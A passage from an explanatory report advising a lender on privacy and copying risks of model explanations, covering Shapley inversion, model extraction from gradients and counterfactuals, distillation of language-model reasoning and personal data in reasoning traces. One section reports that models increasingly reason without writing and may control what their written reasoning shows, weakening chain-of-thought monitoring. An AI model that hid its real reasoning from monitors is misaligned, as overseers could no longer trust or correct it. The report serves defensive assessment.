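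LIME was far from safe here, contrary to what Shokri and colleagues had suspected. The lender also can't use the table as a general ranking of which methods leak most, because Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient leaked about equally on CIFAR-10, but Integrated Gradients leaked more than seven times as much on traffic signs.

The percentages are probably upper estimates, because Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result. In the main experiment, the attacker also held some of the target's real training records. When the attacker had none, the figure for LIME on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, though the one for Shapley values hardly changed.

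The most serious doubt concerns where the non-members came from. When the shadow model's members and non-members came from the same source, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10, which is at or only slightly above chance. The high figures appeared after the researchers took non-members from a different source. They argue that this is more realistic, since real non-members may well differ from training data. But an attack trained this way may partly learn to tell two kinds of picture apart rather than to detect membership. The lender's random split of its 50,000 records avoids this problem.

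*DeepLeak* also doesn't measure marginal leakage, because it has no matching attack that uses only predictions. Ezzeddine and colleagues compare attacks with and without counterfactuals. On their brain-signal data (14,980 records with 14 features), counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, but its precision only from 70% to 71%. Counterfactuals also helped the attack on a second dataset, of Wi-Fi signals inside buildings, and in most tests on networks trained with differential privacy.

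The design is sound, but the reported measures limit what the lender can learn. The paper reports no results at low false-positive rates. It also gives the same figures for accuracy and recall, which happens when recall is averaged over members and non-members. If recall was averaged this way, 77% isn't the share of members the attack found. Some attacks on protected networks had an accuracy of only 26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing if the groups were equal in size, so they were probably unequal. The result is good evidence that counterfactuals can add to leakage, but it doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

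### What an explanation reveals about the person explained

Ruth was never in the training data, so none of these attacks applies to her. Her risk comes from the explanation of her score, which is calculated from her own figures. An attacker can sometimes work backwards from the explanation to recover those figures.

The simplest case is a model that adds up weighted features:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

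Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If the features are independent of one another, Shapley software that fills in feature i replaces its mean with its real value and leaves the rest alone. The expected score moves by wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ), whatever the order. Averaging over all the orders therefore changes nothing, and the Shapley value is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

Anyone who knows the weight and the mean can rearrange this to recover the private figure:

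xᵢ = meanᵢ + φᵢ ÷ wᵢ

Suppose a credit union uses such a model. Each €1,000 of annual income adds 0.04 points, and the mean income is €40,000. One applicant's letter gives income a Shapley value of −0.6. Dividing −0.6 by 0.04 gives −15, so the applicant earns €15,000 less than the mean, or €25,000.

The attacker can work out the weight and the mean from two practice applications. Incomes of €30,000 and €50,000 would return Shapley values of −0.4 and +0.4. The values differ by 0.8 over a range of €20,000, which gives a weight of 0.04 per €1,000. They are equally far from zero, so the mean must be halfway between the two incomes, at €40,000.

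Small errors in the Shapley value grow when the attacker divides by a small weight. If the letter gives the value to one decimal place, −0.6 could represent any value from −0.65 to −0.55, and the income could be anywhere from €23,750 to €26,250. With a weight ten times smaller, the same rounding would leave a €25,000 range of possible incomes. The features that matter most to the score are therefore the easiest to recover.

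Oksuz and colleagues review published experiments on explained records, all from before 2025. In one of these studies, Toma and Kikuchi proved that an attacker with exact Shapley values can exactly recover the inputs to a linear regression, which is a weighted sum like the credit union's. They also tested other models on census, bank-marketing and credit-card data. For these models, the attacker has to search for inputs that would produce the observed explanation, and the risk varied with the model and the search method. Most commercial services return approximate Shapley values, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

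Luo and colleagues showed that approximation doesn't remove the danger. Their attack, in which the attacker uses practice queries to learn how to read a stranger's report, worked against explanation services and tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They tested neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of model built from many decision trees. Neural networks were generally the most exposed, which is a concern for the lender. The attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. They also tested a weaker attacker with no background data about the population. The lender's plan follows this by running Test 2 with and without 20,000 extra records.

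An attacker may also learn something that Ruth never put on the form. Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to infer a person's race or sex from an explanation. The attack worked when the model being explained used the attribute as a feature, and it still worked when they withheld the attribute, because other features correlated with it. Across four datasets and four types of model, explanations alone gave better guesses than predictions alone, and using both together didn't consistently help. Even if the lender leaves sex out of its network, income and years with an employer may differ between men and women, in which case the Shapley values based on them will differ too.

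The lender should compare such a result with a baseline. If 70% of applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is right 70% of the time. The lender should also compare the attack with one that uses only the features the attacker already knows, since those may reveal a person's sex just as well. The lender may not record the attributes being tested, in which case it would need volunteers to supply them.

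An explanation of an image model's prediction is often a map of the regions that mattered, and this map keeps some of the picture's layout. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the original image from the map and the prediction. The rebuilt images were better than those made from predictions alone, and they improved further when the attacker had separate maps for several possible classes. Even when the service gave no explanations, the researchers improved the attack by generating substitute maps themselves. This could matter to a lender that checks identity photos. An auditor would need to test whether someone can recognize the person in the rebuilt image, because image similarity scores can be low even when the face is recognizable, or high just because the background was copied well.

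### A pass and a fail for the lender

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for leakage, so the lender has to decide before it sees any results how much it will accept. The table uses invented figures to show how the lender might interpret some possible outcomes. The Test 1 figures are true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate. The Test 2 figures are the share of people whose monthly debt payments the attacker estimated to within 5%.

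| Test and outcome | Without explanations | With explanations | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, no visible leakage | 1.1% | 1.2% | Pass against this attack |
| Test 1, leakage from explanations | 1.2% | 5.1% | Fail; the lender must change the explanations or who can request them |
| Test 1, leakage from scores | 5.0% | 5.1% | Fail; removing the explanations would hardly help |
| Test 1, leakage in one group | 1.1% overall | 1.3% overall, 9% for people with unusual records | Fail for that group |
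| Test 2, no visible leakage | 9% | 10% | Pass for this feature and this attack |
| Test 2, leakage from the letter | 9% | 85% | Fail, even if Test 1 is a pass |

With 20,000 members and 10,000 non-members, chance can easily move a Test 1 result by 0.1 percentage points, so the first row shows no real difference. Results for small groups are much less certain. In a group of only 50 members, each one the attack identifies adds two percentage points.

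Passing a test shows only that the attacks the team tried did not succeed. For Test 1, the testing team should use both a single cutoff and the comparison for each person that Huang and colleagues introduced. If the lender adds counterfactuals to the test, the team should look for unusually short distances as well as long ones. The team can try 20 versions of an attack and keep the best, as a real attacker might, but it should choose the best version on one set of records and measure it on another, because otherwise some of the apparent leakage will be due to chance.

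Sometimes the lender can tell without an experiment that its explanations reveal personal data. If its model is a weighted sum and it prints exact Shapley values in its letters, the arithmetic is enough to show that a leaked letter exposes the applicant. A lender that returns real customer records as explanations also discloses personal data.

There is little evidence on the questions that matter most to the lender. Of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues review, nine concern membership inference and only four concern inversion. HELOC is the only lending dataset in the membership experiments described here, and those networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 5,000 records, a tenth of what the lender has. *DeepLeak* used only images, and nobody has shown that its percentages or its ranking of methods hold for loan applications.

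Published summaries of whole models have also received little attention, although Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto and colleagues in which a simple imitation of a model sometimes exposed more members than the original. Text and audio have received even less attention. People like Ruth, whom differential privacy in training doesn't cover, have no established privacy guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues call for a formal definition that covers both the record being explained and any private reference data the explanation uses.

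## Testing whether explanations let others copy or game the model

Test 3 in the lender's plan checks whether a rival can copy the network. Explanations can make copying easier, but how much easier depends on the type of explanation and model. A rival can copy the simplest models completely from a single explanation.

### Copying a logistic model with one query

Logistic regression, a common model for credit scoring, adds up weighted features and squeezes the total into a probability. With two features, the formulas are

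z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the weights are w = (0.8, −0.5) and the constant is b = 0.1. A rival who knows none of these numbers submits x = (1, 2). The total z is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the service returns p ≈ 0.475 and the gradient (0.1995, −0.1247).

Each slope in the gradient is p(1 − p) times the feature's weight, so the rival can work backwards:

1. Multiply 0.475 by 0.525 to get p(1 − p) ≈ 0.2494.
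2. Divide both slopes by 0.2494. The results are 0.8 and −0.5, which are the weights.
3. Recover the total from the probability: z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ −0.1.
4. Subtract the weighted features from the total: b = −0.1 − (0.8 − 1.0) = 0.1.

The rival now has the whole model. Without the gradient, each query would give one equation, so the rival would need three queries to solve for the model's three unknowns. With 50 features, the rival would need 51 queries without the gradient, instead of one with it.

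Rounding the gradient doesn't protect the lender's model much. If the service rounds it to (0.20, −0.12), the same steps give weights of about 0.80 and −0.48 and a constant of about 0.06. A copy with these values would disagree with the original only on applicants close to the cutoff.

### Gradients from neural networks

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradients can also reveal a two-layer neural network, even though it has no single set of weights to read off. Each of the network's h hidden units passes on the weighted sum of its inputs only if that sum is positive. Between the places where units switch on or off, the network behaves like a plain weighted sum, so its gradient stays constant.

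The attacker uses binary search along a straight line through the input space to find each point where the gradient changes. Each change gives the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign. Once the attacker has found all h units, they solve a set of equations to get the signs. The number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of features. An attacker who sees only predictions needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as h times the number of features.

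The proof assumes exact gradients and hidden units with linearly independent weights, so the network can't have more hidden units than features. It wouldn't cover a lender's network with 40 features and 200 hidden units, for example. For such cases, Milli and colleagues trained one copy to match the original's predictions and gradients, and compared it with a copy trained on predictions alone.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attacker who wants to copy a model but has no suitable photos to submit to it. The attacker trains a second network to invent inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. To improve these inputs, the attacker needs to know how small changes to them affect the original's output. Older attacks estimate this with extra queries, but a gradient explanation provides it exactly.

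| Model under attack | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only | Accuracy of the copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 (in theory) | Same as the original | Milli and colleagues |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 | 95% | Milli and colleagues |
| Two larger networks (VGG11 and ResNet-18), CIFAR-10 photos | About a tenth as many | | 75% | Milli and colleagues |
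| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 photos, attacker without photos | 2.5 million | 20 million | 81% | Later version of *MEGEX*, as given by Oksuz and colleagues |

The saving was smaller for the larger networks, and it also depended on the architecture the attacker chose for the copy. When Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made practically no difference to the attack.

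Even with an eightfold reduction, an attacker would need 2.5 million queries, which a lender would surely notice. The reduction is also uncertain. In the 2021 experiments, copies made with 20 million queries reached 92.3% accuracy with gradients and 80.6% with the older attack, which doesn't use them. But the older attack's developers had reported 88.1% with the same number of queries. On photos of house numbers, copies reached 92.5% after 2 million queries with or without gradients.

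### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

Ruth's counterfactual revealed a point on the decision boundary because the software looks for the nearest input that changes the decision. If that input were well inside the approved region, the software could find a nearer one by moving back towards the applicant. A rival can also infer from the counterfactual that anyone closer to the applicant than that point gets the same decision as the applicant.

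For linear models, this can be enough to recover the whole boundary. In the logistic model above, with a cutoff at p = 0.5, the boundary point nearest to (1, 2) in straight-line distance is about (1.090, 1.944). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes, +0.090 and −0.056, are in the same proportion as the weights, 0.8 and −0.5. The rival then knows the boundary's direction and one point on it, which together determine the boundary.

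In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that a rival needs only one counterfactual to recover any linear model's decision boundary when the software uses a smooth distance measure. The counterfactual doesn't reveal the scale of the weights. For example, a model with weights (8, −5) and a constant of 1 would make the same decisions as the original, but with more extreme probabilities. If the service also returns the applicant's probability, the rival can work out the scale.

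How much the rival learns depends heavily on the distance measure. If the software instead adds up the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest weight, from 1 to 1.125. The rival learns which weight is largest and one point on the boundary, but can't work out the other weight. For this measure, Otto and colleagues give an attack that typically needs one more counterfactual than the model has features, or three here. Some services return "robust" counterfactuals, which stay a set distance beyond the boundary so that a small change in circumstances doesn't reverse the decision. If the attacker knows that distance, robust counterfactuals roughly double the number of queries the attack needs under this second measure.

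All these query counts assume that the software finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that every feature can take any value. In practice, most software searches only approximately, and features such as missed payments come in whole numbers, so a real rival would probably need more queries. The results are still relevant to lending because, as Otto and colleagues note, banking rules often favour linear models for their transparency.

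In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked neural networks, for which no such shortcut exists. Their attacker submits records and trains a copy on the records and the counterfactuals that come back. With 1,000 queries on Adult, the US census data described earlier, fidelity was 94% to 95% when the attacker had records from the same population. It was about 93% when the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was, and 84% to 86% when the attacker knew neither and submitted random values. On records of Taiwanese credit-card customers, an attacker with records from the same population reached about 97% with 100 queries.

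Aïvodji and colleagues compared this with a copy trained on 8,059 census predictions, which had a fidelity of only 81%. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of counterfactuals. That copy predicted people's true incomes correctly 76% of the time, and about 76% of the people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so it may have learned little more than to give the most common answer. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they pair each refusal with an approval, but an attacker with only predictions could also balance refusals and approvals before training.

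A copy trained on applicants and their counterfactuals can misplace the model's decision boundary. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who earns €2,000 and would approve the same person at €2,800. A copy that has seen only these two points will tend to put the boundary halfway between them, at €2,400, though it is really at €2,800. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) corrected this in *DualCF* by submitting the counterfactual as a new application and asking for its counterfactual. This second counterfactual lies just on the refused side, at perhaps €2,790, so the copy puts the boundary close to €2,800.

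In tests on two credit datasets and one house-price dataset, this method gave the highest fidelity when queries were few, but the gap between the methods, including those that used only predictions, shrank as the number of queries grew. The method also needs a service that tells approved applicants what would get them refused, which the lender has little reason to offer.

Decision trees can be copied exactly. A tree splits applicants with rules about single features, such as "income below €2,000", so it divides all possible inputs into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same decision. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used counterfactuals to locate these splits and recovered trees and random forests (combinations of many trees) that matched the originals on every possible input. Their attack needs the nearest counterfactual within a region of inputs that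 the attacker chooses. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, point out that deployed services rarely provide such counterfactuals.

### LIME and Shapley values on tabular data

The lender's web page shows LIME weights, which reveal the boundary less directly. Oksuz and colleagues had earlier built Autolycus, an attack that uses LIME or Shapley values to choose its next queries. It starts with a few real records, alters the features that the explanation ranks highest, submits the altered records and repeats. It copied several simple models well, but nobody knew how much of its success came from the explanations.

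By default, LIME sorts each numerical feature into four bins before it fits its formula, so Ruth's explanation might refer to an income "between €1,900 and €2,600". An attacker can therefore learn from it which features matter, and can use the edges of the bins as the next values to try. Magara and colleagues tested these two parts of the attack separately on six datasets and five types of model, including logistic regression and decision trees, with limits of 100 or 1,000 queries.

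The rankings had no overall benefit. Choosing features by their Shapley values instead of at random lowered fidelity by 0.2 percentage points on average, and choosing by LIME weights lowered it by 0.6. Results for individual models ranged from 15 points worse to 10 points better.

The bin edges did help, by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a dataset of 17 crops with seven numerical features. But LIME's edges are only the quartiles of the data behind the explanations, and don't depend on the model. In the 12 cases where the edges had clearly helped, Magara and colleagues replaced them with quartiles from the attacker's own data, and the attacker did just as well. For some crop models, one record of each crop was enough to calculate useful edges. The service's edges had a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attacker had no data on most of the classes.

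The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations. It mixes the features of known records to reach new regions, and it finds the decision boundary by repeatedly testing a point between two records with different decisions. Compared with Autolycus using full explanations, its fidelity was about 7 points higher on datasets with numerical features and about 2.5 points lower on datasets with only categorical features.

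So on this kind of data, almost none of the average gain came from what the explanations revealed about the model. This finding has limits that matter to the lender. The attacker knew the model type and saw its probabilities, and none of the models was a neural network. The attack also used only the ranking of the features, not the size of the numbers. A test of rankings would miss the leak in the earlier example, where two exact Shapley values can reveal a weight in a credit union's linear model.

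### What explanations add to predictions

The lender would be partly right to object that a rival can copy its network from predictions anyway, so withholding explanations would only hurt applicants. According to Otto and colleagues, Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that an attacker can copy a linear model as precisely as they like from yes-or-no answers alone. But explanations change the number of queries needed.

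Each gradient saves an attacker at most about one query per feature. As shown earlier, five requests with exact scores are enough to estimate Ruth's four slopes, so a gradient adds little when a model has few features. Milli and colleagues use the same method to convert their attack into one that needs only predictions. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a gradient can replace hundreds of queries there. A gradient also helps more if the lender rounds its scores, because small changes to an application may then leave the score the same.

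Counterfactuals help a rival most when the service otherwise shows only decisions. Suppose a rival knows that the lender refuses an applicant at an income of €2,400 and approves the same applicant at €3,400. Finding the boundary to within €1 would take ten more applications, each halving the gap, whereas one counterfactual gives the same answer. If the service also shows exact scores, the rival can estimate the slope and come close to the boundary in two or three applications, so the counterfactual saves far fewer.

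In Test 3, the lender should test LIME weights and counterfactuals separately, since the evidence against counterfactuals is much stronger. The baseline should be the best attack that uses only scores, with bin edges calculated by the attacker and equal numbers of approvals and refusals in the training data. With a weak baseline, the lender might remove harmless explanations.

Suppose a rival needs 70 queries to copy the model with 95% fidelity from scores alone, and 65 with LIME weights as well. Removing the weights wouldn't stop a rival who can send 1,000 applications. If the page instead showed only decisions, and adding counterfactuals cut the queries needed from 900 to 40, the counterfactuals would be the main copying risk. They would also make any query limit less effective, because 40 applications spread across several accounts look like ordinary business.

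### Gaming an explained decision

For a broker who wants to get clients approved, one explanation may be enough. Ruth needs eight more points, and if the slopes from her letter hold, the changes below would each get her there. (The figures are invented, like the rest of her case.)

| Feature | Change that would be enough by itself | Honest way to make it | Way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 to €3,400 | Earn more | Overstate pay |
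| Monthly debt payments | €900 to about €230 | Pay off loans | Leave a loan off the form |
| Missed payments, last two years | 2 to 0 | Wait until both are more than two years old | Leave them off the form |
| Years with current employer | 8 to 24 | Stay for 16 more years | Give an earlier start date |

If a lender relies on what applicants write, the easiest lie is to leave out missed payments. If the lender gets the number of missed payments from a credit bureau instead, the lie fails, and an explanation that mentions missed payments is safe to give. Before running any experiment, the lender can check whether applicants could lie about each feature, starting with those that applicants report themselves and that affect the score most.

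Counterfactual software doesn't normally distinguish changes that are hard to fake from changes that are easy to fake. In one of Aïvodji and colleagues' examples from the census data, the changes that would move a 33-year-old into the higher income class included getting a doctorate. In another, they included changing occupation from "professional" to "white-collar". A doctorate takes years and leaves a record, but anyone can type a different occupation.

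Applicants can game the model without lying. Ruth could refinance her loans over a longer period, which would lower her monthly payments but not the amount she owes. Her new figures would be true and the lender could verify them, but she might be no more likely to repay. Document checks that catch false statements can't show whether a true change affected the risk.

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to individual explanations. Milli and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that a revealed model is easier to game and then predicts less well, but they didn't test this. The best-known field evidence concerns the release of a whole formula. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households could receive certain social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp jump in the number of households just on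 the eligible side of the cutoff appeared around the time local officials received the formula. The case shows that people will exploit a known cutoff, but because the manipulation involved officials, the lender can't use it to estimate how many applicants would do so after reading a letter.

The lender could look for a similar cluster of scores just above 60. A cluster would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of gaming, because honest applicants who follow a counterfactual also tend to stop when they reach the cutoff. If Ruth really raises her income to €2,800 and reduces her payments to €500, the network receives the same numbers as it would if she had made them up, so no analysis of the score can separate the two cases.

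Later repayment can help distinguish real improvements from gaming for groups of people, though not for one applicant. Suppose a lender expects 12% of borrowers who score 60 to default, and 20% of those who score 52. The lender tracks 400 borrowers who first scored about 52, received an explanation, and reapplied with a score of about 60. If about 48 of them default, the improvements were probably real. If about 80 do, most of the changes affected only the network's inputs, not the borrowers' ability to repay.

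The comparison takes years, and the 20% is hard to estimate because the lender refuses people who score 52 and never sees whether they would have repaid. People who act on an explanation may also be more careful with money than others with the same score, which could hide some gaming. The lender can find out sooner what explanations add by asking testers to get refused applications approved by changing only the unverified features. Half the testers would see the explanations, and all would get the same number of attempts. If both groups succeed equally often, the weakness lies in the unverified features, and the lender would do better to check them than to withhold its reasons.

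## Deciding whether to show a language model's reasoning

LIME and Shapley software analyses a model from outside. Many language models instead write out reasoning before they answer, and a service that displays this text has an explanation interface, even if nobody planned one. Suppose the lender adds a language-model assistant that reads applicants' payslips and bank statements, fills in the figures for the scoring network, and answers questions. For Ruth, it might write that her payslip shows €2,900 before deductions and €500 in deductions, so her monthly income is €2,400.

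Ruth would probably take those lines as the reason for the figure. Even if they aren't, she can check each statement against her payslip and object if the deductions were really €300. But the lines may not describe what produced the answer, because a language model generates both its reasoning and its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning. The assistant also can't explain Ruth's score of 52 by reasoning about it, since a separate network calculated it.

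Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A convincing tone is not evidence that the text is faithful. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write detailed reasoning for answers that other models had already given. The results read like genuine reasoning, including pauses to double-check a step.

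Faithfulness is hard to measure directly, but researchers can measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published such a test in December 2026. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. Models AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The test measures ability rather than faithfulness, because a model that can manage without writing may still rely on what it writes.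 But reading a payslip is far easier than those maths problems, so a strong model could get Ruth's income right or wrong for reasons that never appear in its text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and some later training can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

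### Training another model on the reasoning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. It is the language-model counterpart of a rival copying the lender's network. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and they object when competitors do it without permission. With full reasoning on display, it takes four steps:

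1. Collect thousands of questions, for example in maths or programming.
2. Send each one to the teacher and save its reasoning and its answer.
3. Join the question, reasoning and answer into one training text.
4. Train the student to predict everything after the question, one token at a time.

In the last step, the training software adjusts the student to reduce a loss:

Loss = −ln p(reasoning and answer | question)

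Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text. If the student assigns 10% to a token the teacher wrote, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. An answer such as "−1/3" provides only a few tokens to learn from. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged about 6,100 tokens in the data Zhang and colleagues used, and it also shows the steps that lead to the answer.

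Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of training data from DeepSeek-R1, using 10,000 questions and two small student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition-level maths problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and maths.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
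|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |

Full reasoning helped Llama and Qwen much more than the other two things a provider might show, answers and summaries. Those helped Llama only a little and made Qwen worse. The advantage of full reasoning didn't clearly extend to programming, where it raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%.

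The last row shows why withholding the reasoning is only a partial defence. A second model, which had learned from a much weaker reasoning model, wrote new reasoning to fit R1's summaries and answers. Training on this new reasoning recovered between about a third and all of the advantage of training on full reasoning instead of summaries.

Zhang and colleagues then tried this on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that hides its reasoning. The 10,000 queries cost about $173. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 27.6% after training on answers alone. But it also scored 43.7% after training on R1's own reasoning, which anyone can obtain, so the attack added nothing on this test. When the attacker had only the much weaker reasoning model to start from, the attack raised the score from 19.7% to 31.6%. Stealing hidden reasoning is therefore most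 useful when the target model is well ahead of the open ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax targeted its programming and tool use.

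The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and account data, and that other companies saw the same activity in some cases. It doesn't report how much distillation improved the resulting models. Anthropic was already withholding the full reasoning of its newer Claude models, so the campaigns show that withholding reasoning doesn't stop distillation, though it may make it slower or less effective.

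### What providers show, and why

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page of Amazon's AWS documentation. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to its current models, no setting returns the full text. The summary is written by a different model. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for it. The guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summaries and faster responses as the main benefit of leaving them out. Customers pay for all the reasoning whether it is summarized or left out.

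OpenAI also withholds the full text of its models' reasoning. *Reasoning models*, its 2026 guide for developers, says they can request summaries, though some customers may first have to verify their organisation "to ensure safe deployment". The guide gives no reason for withholding the full text. Zhang and colleagues report that Google's commercial interface also offers summaries.

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 or the Swiss model Apertus, can still read its full reasoning. The lender therefore makes part of its decision about showing reasoning when it picks a model. If it picks one whose provider returns only summaries, it can't later give the full reasoning to Ruth or an auditor.

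Anthropic argues against distillation on grounds of safety and national security, because a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards against uses such as weapons development. Providers also have a commercial interest in keeping competitors from catching up cheaply. Both concerns apply less to the lender, whose assistant reads payslips and has no rare capability to copy. Privacy gives the lender a stronger reason to withhold the assistant's reasoning.

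### Personal data in the reasoning

To check Ruth's income, the assistant may read a bank statement that also shows a pharmacy payment and her sister's account number. Its reasoning can repeat these details even when its answer leaves them out. That does little harm if only Ruth reads the reasoning, but the reasoning may also appear on a call-centre screen or in a log that an outside firm can search.

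*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often personal details appear in models' reasoning. It used 20 invented people, each with a profile of 26 facts, in eight situations such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. In each of the 4,160 combinations, a model had to decide whether to share one fact, such as the person's age, which is relevant to a doctor but not to a restaurant. The prompt told the models to use placeholders for personal details in their reasoning. Across the eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of each model's reasoning texts contained at least one real detail, and at most about 5% contained a placeholder.

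The researchers also increased the length of three models' reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of answers without inappropriate details rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by about 12. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always keep private data from users, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes resumed reasoning in the middle of its answer and disclosed the data there.

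*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) covers a case closer to the lender's, in which an assistant serving one user also holds other people's records. Each prompt contained three invented records and a rule against telling the logged-in user about anyone else. The requests were in six languages and concerned services such as a hospital, a tax office and an insurer. Across four families of reasoning model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer.

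Switching on reasoning in the smaller Qwen3 model improves privacy if the service hides the reasoning, but worsens it if the service shows the reasoning. Without reasoning, 55% of the model's replies disclosed protected data. With reasoning, 42% of the answers did, but 65% of replies disclosed protected data in either the answer or the reasoning.

Other studies support the general finding, but their figures need careful interpretation. In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of 11 kinds of personal data with six models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average leakage from 52.3% to 86.3%, and in one model, leakage of social security numbers rose from 4% to 100%. These percentages count data in the answer as well as in the reasoning, and the step-by-step prompt also differed in wording and format, so the 34-point rise doesn't measure the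 effect of displaying the reasoning.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports leaks in the reasoning and the answer separately for AI agents that combine information from several tools. Across 4,000 cases, sensitive information appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 2,855, only in the reasoning in 440 (11.0%), and only in the answer in 402. Hiding the reasoning would have prevented 440 disclosures and left 3,257 in the answers.

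A model's refusal to answer can itself reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza found that when a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, the larger Qwen3 model refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing. *Loose Lips* (2026) found a similar problem in conversations between agents, where the reasoning versions of Qwen models mostly passed on more private information than the ordinary versions, though one pair showed that reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks.

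Researchers disagree about whether it helps to instruct a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that prompts for the most capable models and extra training for weaker ones greatly reduced personal data with little loss of usefulness. But Green and colleagues found that models mostly didn't follow such instructions, and that removing the data from the reasoning afterwards made the models less useful. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, an added instruction not to repeat personal data made no significant difference for any model. The lender therefore has to test any such instruction on the model it uses.

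### Full display, summaries or auditors

One reason to show a model's reasoning is that people like Ruth can contest a misread payslip only if they know how the assistant read it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, point out that full reasoning also helps users verify an answer and learn from it, and that summaries remove much of the information they need to do so. Outside researchers need access to the reasoning too. *Leaky Thoughts* and Otroshi Shahreza's study could examine reasoning because the models displayed it, so much less is known about personal data in the hidden reasoning of commercial models.

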